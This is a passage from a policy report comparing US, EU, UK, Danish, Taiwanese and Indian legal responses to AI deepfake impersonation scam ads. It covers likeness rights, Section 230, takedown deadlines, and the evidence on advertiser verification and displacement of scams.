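Section 230 bars most claims against platforms over other people's content, but it does not limit "any law pertaining to intellectual property". Reid can sue Meta under a state likeness right if that right counts as intellectual property. Otherwise, Meta can ask the court to dismiss her claim.

The Ninth Circuit decided in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007) that Section 230's intellectual property exception covers only federal intellectual property. It reasoned that state laws differ widely, and a website that anyone in the country can open would otherwise have to satisfy the strictest of them. Judge Seeborg had to follow that precedent when he rejected the investment advisers' argument in *Suddeth*.

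The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, read the words more literally in the newscaster's case, *Hepp v. Facebook*. The exception covers "any law" and does not mention federal law, although other parts of Section 230 distinguish between state and federal law. The majority also reasoned that a right to sell the use of one's image works like a trademark. A dissenting judge did not think the right of publicity was intellectual property.

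How a state describes its right may therefore matter. Tennessee calls it a property right, which fits the exception. In *Ratermann v. Pierre Fabre* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan held that the exception did not apply to New York's statute because it grew out of privacy law. The Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement.

A well-known claimant can try federal trademark law, which forbids false endorsements. Even the Ninth Circuit's reading allows such claims. But the claimant must show that the platform is responsible for the advertiser's conduct. In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), a federal appeals court held that eBay's general knowledge of counterfeits on its marketplace was not enough, and that it had to know about particular listings.

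### Whether federal action has displaced the state laws

Congress has not overridden the laws in the table. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, but an order cannot itself repeal a state statute.

Section 230 overrides some state laws. In August 2025 a federal judge relied on it to strike down a California law that would have required large platforms to block or label deceptive election deepfakes. A state law ordering platforms to search for impersonation ads could face the same challenge, but a law aimed at the advertiser would not.

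### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the federal removal rule for intimate images, on 19 May 2025, and platforms have had to comply with its removal duties since 19 May 2026. The act applies to social media, messaging and image- or video-sharing services, and covers both real images and "digital forgeries", according to the FTC (2026), the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces it. The procedure has four steps:

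1. The person shown, or a representative, sends a request. Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, one website's instructions to the public, asks for a signature, enough information to find the image, a good-faith statement that the person did not consent to its publication, and contact details.
2. The platform has 48 hours from a valid request to remove the image.
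3. Within the same 48 hours, it must remove any identical copies that it knows about, but not re-edited ones.
4. If the platform fails, the person can complain to the FTC, which can seek civil penalties of $53,088 per violation. The act gives the person no right to sue the platform.

The FTC's reported enforcement has so far consisted of letters. Just before the deadline, its chairman wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, Alphabet, TikTok and X, reminding them of their duties, according to a second announcement by the FTC (2026). By 20 May the agency had also sent warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), a guide for people who had received no response within 48 hours.

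Reid cannot use the act to have the fake video removed, however many people it defrauds, because she is fully clothed in it and only recommends an investment. Newsroom America reports that in September 2026 the FTC asked for comments on whether to act against ad-optimisation practices that may help impersonation scams. One option is to update its rule on the impersonation of governments and businesses. That rule would more clearly help a bank whose name a fraudster had copied than it would help Reid.

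### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act, a bill before the US Senate, would give everyone a federal right in their voice and visual likeness. It would go further than the TAKE IT DOWN Act by covering realistic digital copies of all kinds and requiring platforms to keep removed copies from being posted again.

Under the version of the NO FAKES Act introduced in April 2025, the person copied would send a notice to the platform, which would have to remove the copy as soon as technically and practically feasible. The platform would also use a "digital fingerprint", a code computed from the file, to find and remove matching uploads. A platform that did this would be protected from liability. The bill also treats the new right as intellectual property under Section 230, which would end the dispute between the appeals courts for claims under the act.

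The 2025 text would have overridden some state laws, but only for digital copies in expressive works such as films and songs. It would have exempted state digital-copy laws that existed by 2 January 2025, so the ELVIS Act would have stayed in force.

The current version of the NO FAKES Act is S. 4591. Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026) quotes its sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, arguing that AI should not give scammers "a free pass" to exploit people's voices and likenesses. According to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026), platforms could owe up to $750,000 per work and would have to monitor for copies as well as respond to reports. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) describes the basic test as whether the person shown licensed the image.

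The committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026 (McDermott (2026), *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). Some senators had raised free-speech concerns but thought they could resolve them before a full vote (Law360, *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*). On 30 September Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, single-handedly blocked Blackburn's bill on the Senate floor (Raw Story (2026), *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*). If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

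### Denmark's bill

Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, presented a bill on 8 October 2026 that would forbid people to share realistic digital imitations of someone's appearance or voice without consent. It would also give performers a separate protection against imitations of their performances. The government had planned for the rules to start on 1 July 2026, but Stampe now hopes they will take effect at the new year, according to the B.T. article *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026).

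The Danish bill would amend copyright law, but its effect on platforms depends on reports under the Digital Services Act. Today Reid might have to report the fake as fraud, defamation or a breach of data protection law, and a moderator might struggle to judge any of these. The bill would make it illegal in itself to publish the imitation without her consent. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes this firmer basis for reports as one of the draft's aims. An earlier draft protected foreign nationals, so under that version a British presenter could act against copies that appear in Denmark.

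Other EU countries have chosen criminal law. France and Italy have made it an offence to spread certain AI-generated content without consent, according to the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). The French offence applies when it is neither obvious nor stated that the content is artificial.

### What British law offers instead

English courts have refused to create a general right in a person's image. In false endorsement cases, the closest substitute is "passing off", a claim against someone who misleads customers about a connection with the claimant's business. The racing driver Eddie Irvine sued a radio station for passing off after it altered a photograph so that he appeared to be holding a radio with the station's name on it. The Court of Appeal awarded him £25,000 in 2003.

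Irvine won because he had a valuable reputation for endorsements and the picture misled people. In a 2015 case about a T-shirt with a photograph of the singer Rihanna, the same court confirmed that celebrities have no general right to control the use of their image. Rihanna won only because buyers were likely to think she had approved the shirt. An unknown person whose face appears in an ad may have no goodwill to protect.

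Martin Lewis sued Facebook for defamation before he settled, but a defamation claim requires serious harm to reputation. Data protection law also covers people who are not famous, but a company normally has a month to answer a deletion request. The British government asked in a consultation that ended in February 2025 whether the law on digital replicas should change, but it has not created a likeness right.

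### An actor in Nashville and an actor in London

Suppose Dale Mercer, an actor in Nashville, and Nadia Khan, an actor in London, each find a Facebook ad in which an AI copy of them recommends the invented investment firm Harbour Wealth. Neither knows who placed the ad.

| From whom | What Mercer can demand | What Khan can demand |
|---|---|---|
| The fraudster | A court order, damages and profits under the ELVIS Act, without proving that anyone lost money | A court order and damages for passing off if she has commercial goodwill, or for defamation if the ad seriously harmed her reputation |
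| Meta | Removal under its own rules; damages if it knowingly left the copy up and Section 230 does not apply | Removal under its own rules; deletion of her personal data; possibly damages if it left the ad up after her report |
| The maker of the AI tool | Damages if the tool exists mainly to make unauthorised copies | No specific claim to a likeness; possibly data protection |

Mercer has the better right in theory. His claim against the fraudster is simple but probably worthless, because he cannot find the person to sue. That leaves Meta as the main defendant, but the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee, has not settled whether the exception in Section 230 covers state likeness rights. Meta could also argue that its terms require him to sue in California, where the Ninth Circuit's ruling would probably defeat the claim.

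Khan has a weaker right, but Section 230 does not apply to her claim. The UK has kept a hosting defence similar to the EU's, so Meta can lose its protection if it ignores a clear report. She would still have to prove that Meta itself committed a wrong, such as misusing her data. The EU's *Russmedia* ruling does not bind British judges, but it might persuade one that Meta is responsible for data in its ads.

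If the advertiser is instead a real vitamin company with an office and a bank account, Mercer's advantage is much more useful. He can sue it for using his face, even if the vitamins are as described. Khan has to show that customers believed she had endorsed them and that her endorsement had commercial value. In both cases, the people who bought into Harbour Wealth recover nothing from the actor's claim.

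### Parody, news and false notices

People could use a right to control their image to suppress criticism, so most of the laws and bills exempt parody, satire and commentary. Applying these exemptions requires recognising parody and satire, which face-matching software cannot do. Stampe accepts that Danish courts will find it hard to decide what qualifies. Someone turned a photograph of her into a video in which she appeared to speak, and she argues that a satire notice at the end does not stop viewers from taking such a video as genuine.

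The Danish draft also withdraws its protection for satire if the satire amounts to misinformation that seriously endangers other people's rights or interests. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) describes a similar limit in the October bill. Justitia, a Danish think tank, warned that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation". In a question recorded in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*, the parliament's culture committee asked the minister how the government would prevent unintended harm to free expression.

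People can be given control over copies of themselves in ads without outlawing satire. For more than a century, New York has banned the use of a person's face in advertising without permission, and satire has stayed legal because the rule covers only advertising and trade. A comedian who posts a fake Reid in a sketch is commenting, while a firm that pays to show her recommending its product is using her to sell something. Political ads remain difficult because a campaign can pay to show a parody of its opponent.

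News creates a different problem for stay-down rules. A broadcaster that warns viewers about the fake video will probably show part of it, and a fingerprint will match that clip as readily as the original ad. Exempting news in the statute helps only if a person reviews the match or the broadcaster can appeal quickly. Platforms could avoid much of the problem by checking only new ads for matches.

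The hardest objection to answer is that the TAKE IT DOWN Act invites false notices, because it sets no penalty for a dishonest request and gives the person who posted the image no formal right of reply. If a platform thinks that only one request in 20 is valid but expects the FTC to pursue every failure to remove a valid one, ignoring a request would cost it about $2,654 on average (5% of a $53,088 penalty). Removing a lawful post costs it almost nothing. The safest policy is therefore to remove every reported post, as the judges in *Zeran* predicted.

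US copyright law reduces the risk by letting users contest a removal and making people who knowingly send false notices liable for the damage. The 2025 text of the NO FAKES Act also included penalties for false notices. For paid ads, the platform can more simply ask the advertiser for proof of consent. If a rival falsely reported an ad that Reid had agreed to make, the vitamin company could produce its contract and the platform could confirm it with her.

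## Does checking advertisers reduce scams or move them?

Draft rules in the UK and Australia, the EU's Payment Services Regulation and the American SCAM Act would make platforms check at least some advertisers before showing their ads. Supporters expect fraudsters to stop advertising if they can't hide their identities, but fraudsters may instead reach people in another country, on another platform or through another channel. This shift is called displacement.

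Taiwan is the best test because it has required large platforms to verify every advertiser since 1 January 2025. Its government reports that scam ads have fallen by more than 90%. Meta's internal tests found a fall of up to 29%. They also found that Meta's software showed the blocked ads more often to users elsewhere.

### What Taiwan requires

After a sharp rise in investment scams, a 2023 Taiwanese law required platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products. According to the Reuters investigation in Carrier Management, regulators gave Meta extra time to comply but were unhappy with the result. In 2024 they extended the duty to all advertisers and told Meta it would be fined $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta hurried to comply after its staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profits in Taiwan.

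Taiwan's Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act took effect on 31 July 2024. Its detailed rules followed on 30 November, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2024), which enforces the Act against platforms. The duties to verify advertisers and name them on their ads started on 1 January 2025, according to Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*.

The Act covers platforms that sell ad space, attract fraudsters and reach enough people. The ministry's size criteria require monthly visitors above 5% of the population, or about 1.2 million people. The ministry first listed Google, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and the messaging app LINE in September 2024, and added Threads, Meta's text-based network, in 2025.

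Platforms must verify both the person who places an ad and the person who pays for it. Under the ministry's verification rules, individuals show a government document such as a passport, and companies show their registration papers. The platform then confirms that the document belongs to the advertiser, for example with a one-time passcode, a matching bank account, or a live video call with random questions. Anyone acting for an advertiser must prove their own identity and their authority to act. These rules are stricter than Ofcom's draft, which lets platforms choose what evidence to require.

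Each ad must then show that it is an ad, who placed it and who funded it, and disclose any AI-generated or deepfake image of a person. If a fraudster ran the fake video of Anna Reid in Taiwan, the platform would have to put a verified name and an AI notice on it. But neither would show whether Reid had agreed to appear.

Most breaches carry fines of NT$200,000 to NT$10 million (about $7,000 to $345,000). According to Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan* (2024), severe failures to remove scam ads within the Act's 24-hour limit can bring fines of up to NT$100 million. The government can also slow or block a platform's service. Meta received the first fine, NT$1 million, in May 2025 because two Facebook ads did not show who had placed and funded them, according to Focus Taiwan's *MODA fines Meta NT$1 million for ad disclosure violation under anti-fraud act* (2025). Meta's four fines that year totaled NT$18.5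 million.

In August 2026 the ministry fined Meta another NT$5 million for breaking the rule on disclosing AI images of people, and NT$5 million over its handling of scam ads. Meta replied that it had dealt with more than 99% of reported web addresses within the time limit, according to 三立新聞網's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成*.

### What the ministry counted

In December 2025 the ministry told Reuters that stricter rules had cut investment scam ads by 96% and identity impersonation ads by 94% "over the past year". Reuters did not report the underlying counts, but the ministry has published similar ones elsewhere. Other Taiwanese agencies have produced very different numbers:

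| Count | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected investment scam ads a week, from the ministry's scan | 77,484 (worst week) | 837 (average, to end of September) | −99% |
| Suspected impersonation ads a week, from the ministry's scan | 38,139 (worst week) | 1,685 (average, to end of September) | −96% |
| Scam ads removed by Meta in a quarter, from the police | Over 46,500 (April to June) | Over 38,000 (January to March, Facebook only) | About −18% |
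| Scam ads on Meta and Google reported by the financial regulator, per month | 4,274 | 4,666 (January to May) | +9% |

The first two rows come from software that has scanned online ads since December 2023, sorting them by type and flagging those that look high-risk. In early 2024 it scanned more than 10,000 ads a day and flagged about 1,000, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The moda has developed fraud analysis and AI anti-fraud radar tools*. The results count suspicious ads and do not show how many people saw them.

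Comparing the worst week with a later average exaggerates the fall, but probably not by much. If an ordinary week in 2024 had only 10,000 suspected investment ads, the drop to 837 would still be 92%.

A bigger problem is that the counts come without the number of ads scanned. At the early 2024 rate, the software would have examined about 70,000 ads a week, fewer than the 77,484 it flagged in the worst week, so the ministry must have expanded the scan during 2024. Any later change in the scan's size or targets would also change the counts.

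Platforms also turn the fraud patterns the government sends them into training data and detection rules, according to a September 2026 announcement by the Ministry of Digital Affairs. This probably makes them better at catching the kinds of ads that officials already look for, so the scan may show a larger fall in scam ads than users experience. Meta's clean-up of ad library searches in Japan had a similar effect, though there it was deliberate.

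The numbers have mostly stayed low. The weekly averages fell to 237 investment ads and 382 impersonation ads by the end of February 2026, then rose to 388 and 670 in June, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *United Against Fraud* (2026). The June figures are still 99% and 98% below the worst weeks of 2024.

The police and the financial regulator count the ads they find or get removed, so more enforcement can make the problem look worse. Taiwan News reports that the police described an "endless loop" of monitoring and reporting, in which Meta removed ads only after officers notified it. The financial regulator's figures, reported by the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, cover only the first five months of verification, but they still make it hard to believe that scam ads had almost vanished by May 2025.

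### Why 96% and 29% can both be right

Meta found in tests in Taiwan and Singapore that verifying advertisers immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29%, according to internal documents seen by Reuters. The reduction was smaller in some of the results. Because Meta was resisting verification and hoped to avoid its cost, it had little reason to exaggerate the benefits and no reason to look hard for them.

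Meta tested the immediate effect of one measure, while the ministry's scan compared 2024 with a period long after the rules began. Fraudsters may have given up gradually as their accounts failed checks, which an early test would miss. Meta and the ministry may also have counted different ads as scams.

Several other measures started at about the same time. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, Meta was already verifying financial advertisers in Taiwan and using AI to find scams by August 2024. The ministry opened a public reporting portal in September 2024. The police were also sending Meta long lists of ads to remove, and Meta has used facial recognition in Taiwan against fake celebrity ads.

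Suppose Meta and the ministry had counted the same 100 scam ads. Verification would remove 29 of them. To reach the ministry's 96% fall, other measures would have to remove 67 of the remaining 71, or 94%. That is possible, but it would mean most of Taiwan's success came from something other than verification.

The dates do not settle the matter either. Fake celebrity ads fell from more than 30,000 a week in May 2024 to fewer than 1,000 by June 2025, according to Taipei Times (2025). That period begins two months before the Act and seven months before verification, so some of the fall may have come before either. But investment fraud cases fell from 186 a day in December 2024 to 90 by March 2025, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan sees 48% drop in investment fraud cases* (2025), which is when a rule starting in January should have had an effect.

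Meta's removal figures suggest that fraudsters kept trying. The company removed 10.9 million scam ads in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, about 3.1 million of them in 2026, according to *Meta announced its anti-fraud results in Taiwan* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese technology site King of Computer Media. Removals averaged about 477,000 a month in 2026, up from about 355,000 before. Better detection could explain the increase, but if verification had kept most fraudsters from advertising, Meta should have had fewer ads to remove.

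### How blocked ads move abroad

An advertiser on Meta can choose several countries for one ad. If the fraudster behind the Reid video picks Taiwan, Malaysia and Australia but fails Taiwan's check, Meta's software stops showing the video in Taiwan and automatically spends more of the fraudster's budget in Malaysia and Australia.

Meta's staff saw this happen. According to a March 2025 document, revenue from ads blocked in Taiwan was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and the harm would move too. Another analysis concluded that fraudsters would shift to other countries unless Meta enforced verification globally. Staff prepared a briefing on the problem for Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, but Reuters could not establish whether he saw it.

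Reuters reports that Meta recovered much of the lost revenue but gives no percentage. The percentage matters because scam ads that move abroad offset the fall in Taiwan. For example, if 100 scam ad views in Taiwan fall by 29, and we assume that 80% of those 29 reappear abroad, other countries gain about 23 views and the worldwide fall is only about 6.

| Fall in Taiwan | Share that reappears abroad | Worldwide fall |
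|---|---|---|
| 29 views | None | 29 |
| 29 views | 80% | About 6 |
| 96 views | 80% | About 19 |
| 29 views | All | 0 |

A 96% fall with heavy displacement therefore prevents fewer scam views than a 29% fall with none. The harm also depends on who sees the ads. In the second row, if viewers abroad are 25% more likely to lose money than viewers in Taiwan, the 23 extra views abroad do about as much harm as the 29 avoided in Taiwan would have done.

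Meta could prevent this kind of displacement by rejecting an ad everywhere when its advertiser fails a check in one country. Applying a rule across a larger market would also leave fewer places for the ads to go. An EU rule for all advertisers would cover 27 countries at once, but the EU's planned licence check covers only financial advertisers.

Fraudsters can also move from ads to ordinary posts within the same country. King of Computer Media reports that, in Taiwanese police data from August 2026, cases involving online posts and one-page shopping sites rose by 56% and losses rose by 733%. Criminals had attracted victims through Threads posts offering cheap farm produce and fan merchandise. The publication concludes that scammers moved to posts because platforms had largely blocked their ads. This is plausible because verification covers ads but not ordinary posts. However, different criminals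 may be running the shopping scams, and the growth might have happened anyway.

### Singapore and Google

Singapore also requires Meta to verify advertisers. Singapore police reported in February 2024 that more than 90% of the country's social media fraud victims had met the scammers on Facebook or Instagram. In December 2025 the Ministry of Home Affairs still complained that Meta's products "have persistently been the most common platforms used by scammers". The ministry asked Meta for a formal explanation and said it would broaden its verification measures, including some that require facial recognition to protect public figures.

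Singapore was therefore unwilling to rely on identity checks alone. The reported 29% covers Singapore and Taiwan together, so it does not show how well the rule worked in Singapore.

Google has applied verification more widely. It began its programme in 2020 and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers. At Meta, 55% of advertising revenue came from verified sources in 2024, and the company later put the share at 70%. Google's figure is a share of advertisers and Meta's are shares of revenue, so they are not comparable. A few verified companies can bring in most of the revenue while millions of small advertisers remain unverified.

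Taiwan's National Police Agency reported that in July 2024, before Taiwan's universal rule, 97.9% of people defrauded in investment scams had first encountered the scam through an ad on Meta and 2.1% through an ad on Google. This rough comparison fits the idea that verification works.

Since 2022 Google had also allowed only firms licensed by Taiwanese regulators to advertise financial services in Taiwan, and it limited how widely new accounts could advertise, 鉅亨網 reported in 2024. A licence check is much harder for an investment fraudster to pass than an identity check. Google's ads also often reach people who are searching for something, while Meta's appear in a feed.

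Meta's share of scams in Taiwan stayed high after it verified its advertisers there. If scam ads on Meta had fallen by 96% while Google's stayed the same, Meta's share of the July 2024 total would have dropped from 97.9% to about 65%. In one week in spring 2025, nearly 93% of the scams confirmed by the ministry's portal came from Meta's platforms, according to Taiwan News. In the first four months of 2026, Meta's platforms accounted for 84% of cases in Interior Ministry figures. These later numbers include posts and other kinds of fraud, so they do not disprove a 96% fall in scam ads, but they suggest that verification is not the main reason for the gap between the two companies.

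Much fraud remains even with near-universal verification, as Google's 602 million scam-linked ads in 2025 show. No independent study has yet compared platforms using the same sampling method.

### Advertisers who pass the check

Meta found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had submitted their details. Unverified advertisers are therefore riskier as a group, but many who pass verification still break the rules.

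Some fraudsters use hijacked or rented accounts, or pay someone else to register. The ministry says fraudsters in Taiwan rotate accounts and impersonate other people to avoid detection. It has asked platforms to strengthen identity checks on high-risk accounts in 2026 and to find accounts connected to those they ban.

Other scammers hide behind a real company. Meta found that an advertising firm in Tainan, Taiwan, was publishing many ads that impersonated investment experts. An identity check would not necessarily have stopped a registered local business, but knowing who it was made it easier to pursue. Meta disabled the firm's accounts and passed information to the government, and prosecutors and police broke up the group. Verification can therefore help after an ad has run, if it leads to someone the police can reach.

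The strength of the check also matters. A copied document and a passcode sent to a phone are weaker evidence of identity than a live conversation with the person the document identifies. Under Taiwan's rules, platforms can use either method and should match it to the risk.

### The cost to Meta and to small businesses

Meta estimated that verifying all its advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion. A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser, but Meta says it rejected the company because its process took too long. At $20 each, $2 billion would pay for 100 million checks, so Meta's estimate probably includes other expenses or repeated checks.

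Meta's staff also warned that blocking unverified advertisers could cost up to 4.8% of total revenue. That is about $7.9 billion based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, or roughly four times the cost of the checks. Reuters reported separately that the scam ads Meta considers "high risk" bring in up to $7 billion a year. Part of the feared loss is therefore revenue from fraud, which governments have no reason to protect. The rest would come from honest advertisers who could not or would not complete the check.

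According to Meta's documents, the company could introduce universal verification in any country in less than six weeks. It planned to announce a worldwide commitment in the first half of 2025, but postponed and then cancelled the announcement. Another obstacle besides cost was staff's fear of losing sales of a subscription that gives businesses a verified badge for up to $349.99 a month.

A fixed fee can be a serious expense for small advertisers. A baker who spent $50 on one ad and had to pay the $20 for the check herself would pay 40% more, while a fraudster who expects to steal thousands would hardly notice the fee. The platform could pay for the check, or charge the fee only once an advertiser's spending passed a certain level, though fraudsters might then open many small accounts to stay below that level.

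Publishing names could also deter people who sell from home or have a stalker from advertising. The draft Taiwanese rules that Baker McKenzie describes would require individuals to show their legal name and the area where they live. The Act relaxes the rule by letting platforms name only the advertiser or only the funder when both are verified and low-risk.

Mistakes may be harder to put right. Winkler Partners explains that the Act protects platforms from claims for damage they cause while complying with it, such as by suspending an innocent user's account. A shop that loses a week of sales at its busiest time because software misread its documents might therefore get no compensation. Quick appeals to a human reviewer would reduce the harm.

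### How to find out whether verification works

Meta could settle much of the disagreement by introducing verification in stages. It could put twelve countries in random order and start verification in three of them every three months, while keeping its other anti-scam measures the same everywhere. If scams fell in each group soon after verification began there, and not before, verification would be the likely cause.

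An outside body would need to draw a random sample of ad views in each of the twelve countries and decide which ads were scams. If 1% of views were of scam ads, a sample of 100,000 views in one country would contain about 1,000 of them, give or take 60, which is precise enough to detect a fall of 29%. Publishing the number of views sampled alongside the number of scams would avoid the main problem with Taiwan's figures.

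Comparing countries might still miss displacement. Ads blocked in Taiwan could spread across dozens of larger markets, where the rise in each would be too small to notice. A better test would follow the advertisers who fail the check and compare how often people worldwide see their ads before and after it. Banned fraudsters who return under new names would escape this count, but the random samples would still pick up their ads.

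Meta already has the results of its tests in Taiwan and Singapore, including where the blocked ads went, so regulators do not have to wait for a new experiment. The European Commission and Ofcom can both demand information from the company. They would learn more about verification from the share of views that reappeared abroad than from another count of removed ads.

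## Does faster removal prevent harm?

Advertiser checks miss some fraudsters, and platforms then have to take their ads down. Several governments now require platforms to do this within a fixed number of hours. These deadlines probably make platforms act faster, but it is much less certain that they save people money. The deadline is counted only from when someone reports the ad, and a fraudster can replace the ad after it is removed.

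### How long platforms have

India has the shortest deadlines. Until February 2026, platforms there had 36 hours to obey an official removal order and 24 hours to act on a complaint about nudity or impersonation. Since 20 February they have had three hours for orders and two hours for these complaints, according to the law firm Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026). A minister confirmed both limits in parliament on 6 August, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). The two-hour limit applies to impersonation, so it should cover the fake video of Anna Reid.

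| Rule and status | What starts the clock | Who can send notice | Time allowed | What must go | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act; in force | Official notice | Police and other government agencies | 24 hours | Scam ads | Notices list ads by web address |
| US, TAKE IT DOWN Act; removal duties in force since 19 May 2026 | Valid request | The person shown or a representative | 48 hours | Intimate images only | Known identical copies |
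| India, official orders; in force since 20 February 2026 | Order or notice | Courts and authorised agencies | 3 hours | Any unlawful content | Large platforms must find exact copies |
| India, complaints; in force since 20 February 2026 | Complaint | The person shown or someone acting for them | 2 hours | Nudity, impersonation, morphed images | Exact-copy rule covers official orders only |
| EU, Digital Services Act; in force | Knowledge, often from a report | Anyone | "Expeditiously" | Illegal content | If a court orders it; a Frankfurt court also requires a search after a report |
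| UK, Ofcom codes; draft | Awareness from any source | Anyone | "Swiftly" | Fraudulent ads | Not settled; Ofcom planned a separate proposal on detection software |
| Australia, platform code; draft, due 31 March 2027 at the earliest | Grounds for suspicion | Anyone | Suspension during an investigation of up to 28 days, then removal "as soon as practicable" | Scams | The same or substantially similar content |
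| China, Civil Code; in force | Notice | The person harmed | Promptly | Content that violates that person's rights | No express duty |

Of the fixed deadlines, only Taiwan's is specifically for scam ads. The Taipei Times reported that under the rules proposed in September 2024, a platform could also comply by restricting an ad's exposure. The Australian Treasury's draft also has a 24-hour limit, but only for acknowledging a report, which a platform can do with an automatic reply.

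### The hours before anyone reports the ad

Suppose 10,000 people an hour see the fake video of Reid, and someone reports it after 36 hours. If the platform takes the full time allowed, the video runs for 84 hours under a 48-hour rule and gets 840,000 views. A 24-hour rule would stop it at 600,000 and a three-hour rule at 390,000. Instant removal after the report would still leave the 360,000 views from the first 36 hours.

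An earlier report can therefore prevent more views than a shorter deadline. If someone had reported the video after 12 hours, a 24-hour rule would have stopped it at 360,000 views, fewer than under the three-hour rule with the later report. If the fraudster ends the campaign after 30 hours, before any report, the video gets 300,000 views under every rule.

People often report fraudulent ads late or not at all. Some participants in Ofcom's research took more than a month to realise that an ad was fraudulent. In a 2021 survey by Which?, 43% of victims of online scam ads had not reported the ad to the platform. Ofcom therefore advises platforms not to rely on user reports alone.

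Removing an ad also doesn't protect people who have already clicked on it. If Peter has left his phone number on the fake newspaper page, the call-centre agent can still phone him after the ad is gone. The Australian draft would require platforms to take reasonable steps to notify people as soon as practicable if a suspected scam may have affected them. A message that reached Peter before he transferred his savings could help him more than taking the ad down a few hours sooner.

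### What happens to a report

Some user reports do not lead to removal. In the Which? survey, 34% of victims who had reported a scam ad to Google said that it stayed up, and 26% said the same of Facebook. Those answers are five years old and depend on people's memories. According to internal Meta documents that Reuters described in November 2025, the company's staff estimated in 2023 that users sent about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of those reports. That estimate covers private messages, not ads.

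In Taiwan, anyone can report a suspicious ad or message to a government portal, and the responsible agency checks it before telling the platform to remove it. The Ministry of Digital Affairs counted 1,105,170 reports between 30 September 2024 and 13 July 2026, and officials confirmed 542,082 of them (49%) as fraudulent. The ministry says the portal and other agencies' work led to the removal of more than 500,000 scam ads and messages. Eight volunteers each sent more than 10,000 reports, so together they supplied at least 7% of the total.

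The unconfirmed half of the reports may include duplicates and ads with too little evidence against them, so the ads in it were not necessarily honest. Still, a platform that removed everything people reported would probably take down a lot of lawful content, which is a good reason to have someone check first. But checking takes time, and the platform's 24-hour deadline starts only when the official notice arrives.

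The format of a notice can also delay removal. From May 2025, the Taipei city government sent Meta paper notices every day or two, listing fraudulent ads by web address. Meta missed some of the deadlines, explaining that its staff had to type in long strings of characters and confused the digit 1 with the letters I and l, and 0 with O. The digital ministry (MODA, 2025) still fined Meta NT$2.5 million (about $86,000) and told it to handle paper notices more efficiently. Since 1 September 2025, all local governments have been able to send notices electronically through the portal.

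### Copies and replacements

A fraudster who loses an ad can upload another. Suppose Reid's impersonator posts a new version of the video within minutes of each removal, and each version runs for 36 hours before anyone reports it. The fraudster then has to upload a video every 39 hours under a three-hour rule and every 84 hours under a 48-hour rule, but the videos reach about 10,000 people an hour under both. In that case, a shorter deadline reduces views only if replacing the ad takes the fraudster time or money, for example because the platform also bans the account and checks new ones.

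The evidence on how long scam ads run and how often they return comes mostly from individual cases. Some fakes of the German brand Finanzfluss stayed up for about two months after the company reported them, and near-identical ones kept appearing. The Facebook pages that Debunk.org reported to Meta had run an estimated 225 ads each on average. A platform that deletes such ads one at a time will usually lag behind the new ones, so removing the page or banning the advertiser prevents more harm.

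India has gone furthest in requiring platforms to find copies of removed content. Large platforms must use automated tools to find and remove content "exactly identical" to anything they have removed under an official order. Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026, *What is Modi’s automated takedown law*). Meta attributes the increase to automated detection of identical copies, not more legal requests.

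Official figures in Sinha (2026), *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court*, indicate how many copies there can be. Indian agencies sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses between March and July 2026. Even if all of them had pointed to Facebook or Instagram, Meta would have restricted roughly 18 items for each. The comparison is rough because the figures for addresses and restrictions cover periods that only partly overlap, and some content may have been restricted under older orders.

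Exact matching works poorly against fraud because fraudsters, unlike most ordinary users who share a post, have a reason to re-edit their videos. Australia's broader draft rule would be harder to evade, but it would require software to assess similarity, which would probably lead to more mistakes.

### Does legal pressure make platforms faster?

In the clearest experiment, Li Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X in 2024 and reported half as non-consensual nudity and half as copyright infringement. X removed every image in the copyright group within 25 hours. It removed none of the others in three weeks (also recounted in Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*).

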